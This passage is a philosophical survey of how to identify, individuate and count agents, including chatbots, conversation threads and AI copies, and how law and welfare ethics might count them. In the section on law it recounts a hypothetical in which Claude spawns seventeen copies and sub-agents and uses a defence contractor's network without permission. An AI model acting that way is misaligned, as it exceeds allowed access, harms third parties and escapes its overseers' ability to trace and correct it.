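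Kenton, Kumar and colleagues make a similar objection in *Discovering Agents* (2022), using the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock is ideally placed to stop the water, but it would stay as it was if the pipe were wider. They define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently, and testing for this requires intervening.

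In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can step left or right. The floor is icy, so a quarter of the time it slips and ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Stepping right therefore gets the cheese with probability

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7,$$

and stepping left with probability 0.3. Suppose experimenters now put the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, and give the mouse enough trials to notice. If it wants cheese, it will start stepping left. It will also start stepping left if the cheese stays where it was but the ice gets so bad that the mouse usually slips.

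The same method can separate goals from means. The mouse cares about its position only because of the cheese, so if the experimenters make getting cheese independent of where it ends up, changes in the ice should stop affecting its choice.

The two definitions can classify the same system differently. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of Go, includes a network that proposes moves. Orseau and colleagues think it is natural to describe AlphaGo as an agent, because "it wants to win" is far simpler than a list of its weights. Kenton and colleagues wouldn't generally count a trained network of this kind as an agent, because it stops adapting when training ends. Nor would they count a thermostat alone, because it would keep switching the heater on in a cold room even if someone had rewired the heater to cool the room. But the thermostat's designers would have built it differently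 had they known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues do count the thermostat together with the process that created it.

This result is less odd than it looks. Someone playing against the network can safely predict that it will try to win, but someone about to change the rules of Go needs to know whether it will try to win under the new ones. But fixed weights don't always prevent adaptation. Kenton and colleagues say that we can tell people in ordinary language that the consequences of their actions have changed. By the same standard, a chatbot with fixed weights would pass the test if it changed its plan when told that two buttons had been swapped.

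A complete lookup table could also pass the test. Changes in the world normally reach a system only through its inputs, so two systems that respond alike to every possible sequence of inputs will adapt alike. The test can distinguish systems that match only under passive observation, but it can't distinguish systems with the same input-output behavior unless experimenters also intervene on their internal parts.

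The procedure can also miscount agents. When a person and a robot assistant share exactly the same goal, it assigns all their decisions to one agent. It can also miss an agent that benefits only from how others react to its policy, such as a shopkeeper who prosecutes thieves only to deter future ones. Kenton and colleagues admit both errors, which arise when a case breaks one of their assumptions. They also accept that the result depends on which variables the experimenter includes. For example, a learning system with an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that rates them contains two agents in a detailed model and one in a coarser model. They regard both models as accurate.

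*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the procedure finds an agent in the mouse example only when the diagram includes separate variables for the rules that govern the mouse, the ice and the cheese. A diagram without these variables describes essentially the same situation. The paper proposes a continuous measure of goal-directedness that doesn't need them.

### Kinds of agent, and how many of each

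Once we know which systems are agents, predictive equivalence sorts them very well. Two agents belong to the same behavioural kind if their agent models, which predict actions from observations, match for every possible sequence of observations. Agents of the same kind can be in different states, as when two parity boxes of the same make show different words.

Exact matching is often too strict, since two chess programs that play differently in one obscure position would count as different kinds. If small differences are allowed, version 2 of a program may be close enough to version 1 to count as the same kind, and version 3 close enough to version 2, even though versions 1 and 3 are too far apart. Closeness therefore doesn't sort agents into separate classes, and someone has to decide where one kind ends.

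Sorting agents by their predicted behavior, however finely, tells us what kinds there are but not how many agents there are. One copy of a chess program and ten thousand copies have the same agent model. Watching them all at once doesn't always help. Suppose a tower has two clock faces that always show the same time. Each face might have its own mechanism, or they might share one, and a perfect record of both faces would look the same either way. To find out, someone has to interfere with the mechanism behind one face and see whether the other face changes too.

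*Individuality from information and intervention* (Doubrovinski, 2026) gives an exact version of this point, with proofs written by Anthropic's model Claude. Its example is a row of cells that each hold two bits. Two distant stretches of the row have the same pattern in their first bits, and all the second bits are 0. Under one rule, nothing ever changes. Under another, the first bits stay put while the second bits move one cell to the right at every step. Since the second bits are all 0, moving them makes no visible difference, so the two systems have identical records forever. But a 1 written into the second bits of the left-hand pattern would stay there under the first rule and eventually reach the other pattern under the second.

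Doubrovinski treats exact copies as distinct individuals if changes to one can't affect the other. The copies are clearly separate under the static rule, but the definition doesn't guarantee that they are separate under the moving rule. Any method based only on the record has to treat the two cases alike, whatever measure of information it uses.

### Following one agent through time

Predictive equivalence is neither sufficient nor necessary for an agent to persist. To see that it isn't sufficient, suppose a company pauses a software agent and restores it on two machines. Both restored agents have the same distribution over futures as the paused one. If that made each numerically identical to the original, they would also be identical to each other. But they are two different agents, because the company can delete one and leave the other running.

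Adding the condition that there be only one candidate doesn't seem to make equivalence enough for identity. Whether the agent on the first machine is the original would then depend on whether an engineer in another building had pressed "restore" a second time, which seems like the wrong sort of fact to settle it.

Equivalence isn't necessary either. People respond differently after learning something, but on almost any view they are still the same people. Even the parity box changes its profile each time someone presses 1. Systems pass through causal states, so if an agent had to stay in one to remain the same agent, it couldn't survive any event that affected its future behaviour.

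A better proposal compares the later agent with what the earlier one *would have become*. Let *w* be everything the agent received between Monday and Friday, and let $b(v)$ be its output after further inputs *v*. For a deterministic agent, we can require that

$$b_{\text{Friday}}(v) = b_{\text{Monday}}(wv) \quad \text{for every } v.$$

This allows for learning, since Friday's agent only has to respond as Monday's would have after the same week. But both restored copies still pass if they receive the same inputs, and so would a Swampman who appeared by coincidence on Friday. The requirement also fails if a stroke, a software update or anything else outside the listed inputs changes the agent. We could add strokes and updates to the list, but we would first need to decide which alterations an agent can survive, and the formula gives no way to decide that.

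### Causes, boundaries and interventions

Requiring a causal connection between earlier and later states rules out Swampman, because nothing in Davidson's brain caused Swampman's to be as it is. It doesn't rule out either of the restored copies, because one earlier state can cause several later ones, and the paused agent caused both copies.

Doubrovinski defines such trees precisely. A lineage is a series of regions, one for each moment, whose contents change by only a few bits from one step to the next. Most changes that someone might make to an earlier region must also remain recoverable from the later ones. The contents may still change completely over a long time, so a learner can remain one individual.

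A lineage depends on how much information gets through, as well as whether any does. One process might move a pattern intact along a row of cells, while in another each cell passes on only whether it contains an odd number of 1s. The two processes look identical for some patterns, and in both an intervention on any cell can affect what happens later. But only the first preserves the intervention in full and so gives a lineage.

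Doubrovinski applies the idea to the ship of Theseus. Someone replaces the ship's planks one at a time and later assembles the old ones into a second ship. Before the work begins, a change to the ship could affect both later ships, so there is one individual. Once the old planks are in storage, a change to them can affect only the reassembled ship, and a change to the hull can affect only the repaired one. There are then two individuals, and Doubrovinski thinks there is no further fact about which is the original.

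Suppose the next state of each cell in a grid depends only on whether an odd number of its four neighbours are on. Doubrovinski proves that a square pattern *q* cells wide then splits into four separate individuals by step *q*, and that at certain later steps all four are exact copies of the original.

A causal connection also needs a boundary, or the air an agent breathes would be part of its lineage. Doubrovinski suggests that a region is autonomous if changes inside it fully affect its later counterpart while changes just outside it have almost no effect. In the grid that makes four copies, every region of the same shape does equally well on this test, so the test doesn't single out any of them. A wall made of ordinary cells doesn't help, because random changes to the region would break the wall too. Doubrovinski thinks a useful example would need a membrane that repairs itself, which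 is close to the error correction that Krakauer and colleagues wanted. Nobody has yet constructed an example for which the definition provably works.

### A conversation that moves between machines

Chatbots separate several of these conditions. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, quote the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who argued in 2025 that the companion people seem to meet in a chatbot is an illusion. A data centre in Vancouver might produce one reply, and data centres in Virginia and Texas the next two. Many models also send different queries through different sub-networks. Birch allows that a model might have momentary mental states, but thinks that only the text, and nothing with a mind, lasts from one reply to the next. He compares a new machine reading the text to a new doctor taking over a patient's notes.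 According to *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, which disputes his claim, Birch expects the illusion to persuade millions of users that AI systems are conscious.

Keeling and Street answer that a new doctor has different memories and habits, whereas another copy of the same model doesn't. Given the same text and settings, the copies in Virginia and Vancouver would assign the same probabilities to each possible reply. Switching machines is then like secretly replacing a parity box with another of the same make that shows the same word. This argument works only if the model stays the same, and they concede that a service may send easy and hard questions to different models.

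Their main reply is that the character exists in the conversation, where the user and the model keep predicting each other, and that Birch looks for it in the wrong place. They assume, for the sake of argument, that Dennett is right to tie mental states to efficient and reliable prediction. They contrast the character with Wilson, the volleyball that the castaway Chuck befriends in the film *Cast Away*. If Chuck's brother joined him on the island, the two would have no reason to agree about what Wilson was thinking, because the ball never does anything that could correct them. Two users of a chatbot, however, can each predict whether it will refuse a request, then make the request and see who was right.

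Useful predictions aren't quite enough to show that a character has a mind, as Keeling and Street show with a game of Dungeons & Dragons. A player called Roberta plays a ruthless queen, and her friend can predict the queen's next move from the queen's desires. But he can predict it just as well from Roberta's desires to play a ruthless queen and have fun, which also explain what happens when she steps out of character. So there is no need to suppose that the queen has a mind. Keeling and Street think chatbots are different because no unified mind behind the character corresponds to Roberta.

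That may be premature, because chatbots also step out of character, for instance when a user persuades one to play somebody else. Someone who treats the model as a mindless system for continuing text may predict these lapses better than someone who considers only the character, and by Keeling and Street's own standard that would count against the character having a mind. Keeling and Street could respond that the character still gives much better predictions of ordinary conversation. They argue only that characters plausibly have minds if Dennett's approach is right, and they take no position on whether characters are conscious.

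On persistence, they follow Parfit, who held that psychological continuity consists of overlapping links between earlier and later mental states. For example, a chatbot that a user has told off for being condescending may later apologise more readily, whichever machine is running it. They compare this to the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride*, a role that a series of men take over from one another. They leave unsettled how to count agents that exist at the same time. If two men sailed as Roberts at once in different seas, people could predict both men's behaviour from the same beliefs and desires, but successful predictions wouldn't show whether there was one pirate or two.

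In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that we are talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation, rather than to an abstract model or a piece of hardware. This answer does allow us to count agents. He calls the entity a "quasi-agent" with "quasi-beliefs". Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, complains that Chalmers concentrates on the mechanics and says too little about experience.

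Conversation threads do well on the intervention test, because secretly editing the third message may change the rest of that conversation but leaves other conversations unaffected. A thread can also move between machines, with one reply computed in Vancouver and the next in Virginia. Activity in the Vancouver computer can then affect the Virginia reply only if it leaves a trace in the text or other saved data. Each reply is therefore causally connected to the next, but much more narrowly than a person is from one minute to the next.

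Some products blur the boundary between conversations by letting one draw on memories of another. A thread can also split. If a user edits an earlier message and keeps both continuations, the two conversations share a past, as the two restored agents did. If the company replaces the model partway through, the thread continues, but its likely replies may change a great deal. Keeling and Street suggest that similar models might preserve continuity, but they leave open how similar the models must be.

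The philosopher Christopher Register has written about the moral risks of miscounting such beings. Suppose one model is holding a million conversations and that whatever takes part in them can suffer. If each thread has its own subject, treating the model as a single subject could mean overlooking nearly all the suffering. Deleting a thread might also end a life rather than only remove some of the model's memories. Counting too many subjects is risky too. People might give up things they need for subjects that don't exist, and if every thread had a claim to protection, a company could create as many claimants as it liked by opening more conversations. Predictive equivalence doesn't help here, because the predictions would be the same whether there were a million sufferers or one.

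### Counting agents in law

Courts may have to count AI agents before philosophers agree on how. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical user in 2030 who lets Claude speed up a slow internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out some smaller, cheaper agents. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the user's network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. The smaller agents no longer exist, and nobody can identify the version of Claude that approved the plan. It is unclear whether the original Claude and its seventeen copies are one agent or eighteen.

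Arbel and colleagues think the law needs two kinds of identity for AI agents, because agents will increasingly make decisions that no human reviews. "Thin" identity ties each action to a human who may be responsible for it. "Thick" identity picks out the AI agents themselves as lasting units with coherent goals, so that courts can penalise the right one. Their argument for penalising AIs is purely practical and doesn't assume that AIs are conscious.

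One proposal is a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Each of its official actions would need a digital certificate, which the AI in charge could share with other AIs for limited purposes. The certificate would be traceable to the human owners, which would establish thin identity. Thick identity is supposed to emerge from competition. AIs need money and computing power for almost any goal, so an AI that controls an A-corp has a strong reason to share control only with AIs that want the same things. An A-corp whose AI shared control with AIs that had other goals would waste its resources and fail.

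This approach makes agents countable without establishing how many there already were, much as company law doesn't depend on how many minds a firm contains. Kenton and colleagues' procedure can merge two agents that share a goal, which is a mistake if we want to know how many there are. It is close to an advantage if we want to deter them, because a fine will deter both if it takes away resources that both want to use. A fine can deter only something that would act differently if the consequences changed, which is how Kenton and colleagues define an agent.

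The main weakness is that harmful actions don't always need a certificate. In the story of the defence contractor, an AI uses a neighbour's network without signing anything. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption won't be enough and discuss legal mandates, but a mandate would have to make it hard for AIs to get computing power outside an A-corp. Their prediction that competition will produce A-corps with coherent goals is also untested.

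### Choosing a criterion

To forecast an agent's behaviour, it is mostly enough to know what kind of agent it is. Testing one copy of a fixed program gives good evidence about all the others, and for the same reason, agreement among a thousand copies shouldn't be counted as a thousand independent opinions. The forecaster still needs to know how many copies are running to estimate their total effect. A court needs to know who could have prevented the harm and who would respond to a penalty. Someone concerned with welfare needs to know how many subjects of experience there are, if any, and the answer depends on disputed views about experience as well as on causes and boundaries.

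| Purpose | What to count | Most useful criterion | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Behavioural kinds, and the copies of each | Predictive equivalence in the situations that are likely to arise | Agents that match in familiar situations may differ in new ones |
| Liability of humans | Actions, and the people behind them | A causal record that leads from each action to an owner | An agent may act without leaving a record |
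| Liability of AI agents | Units that a penalty would deter | Whether behaviour changes when its consequences do | The unit may split or vanish before the penalty arrives |
| Welfare | Subjects of experience | No agreed criterion; causal continuity and internal organisation are candidates | Behaviour alone can't show how many subjects there are |
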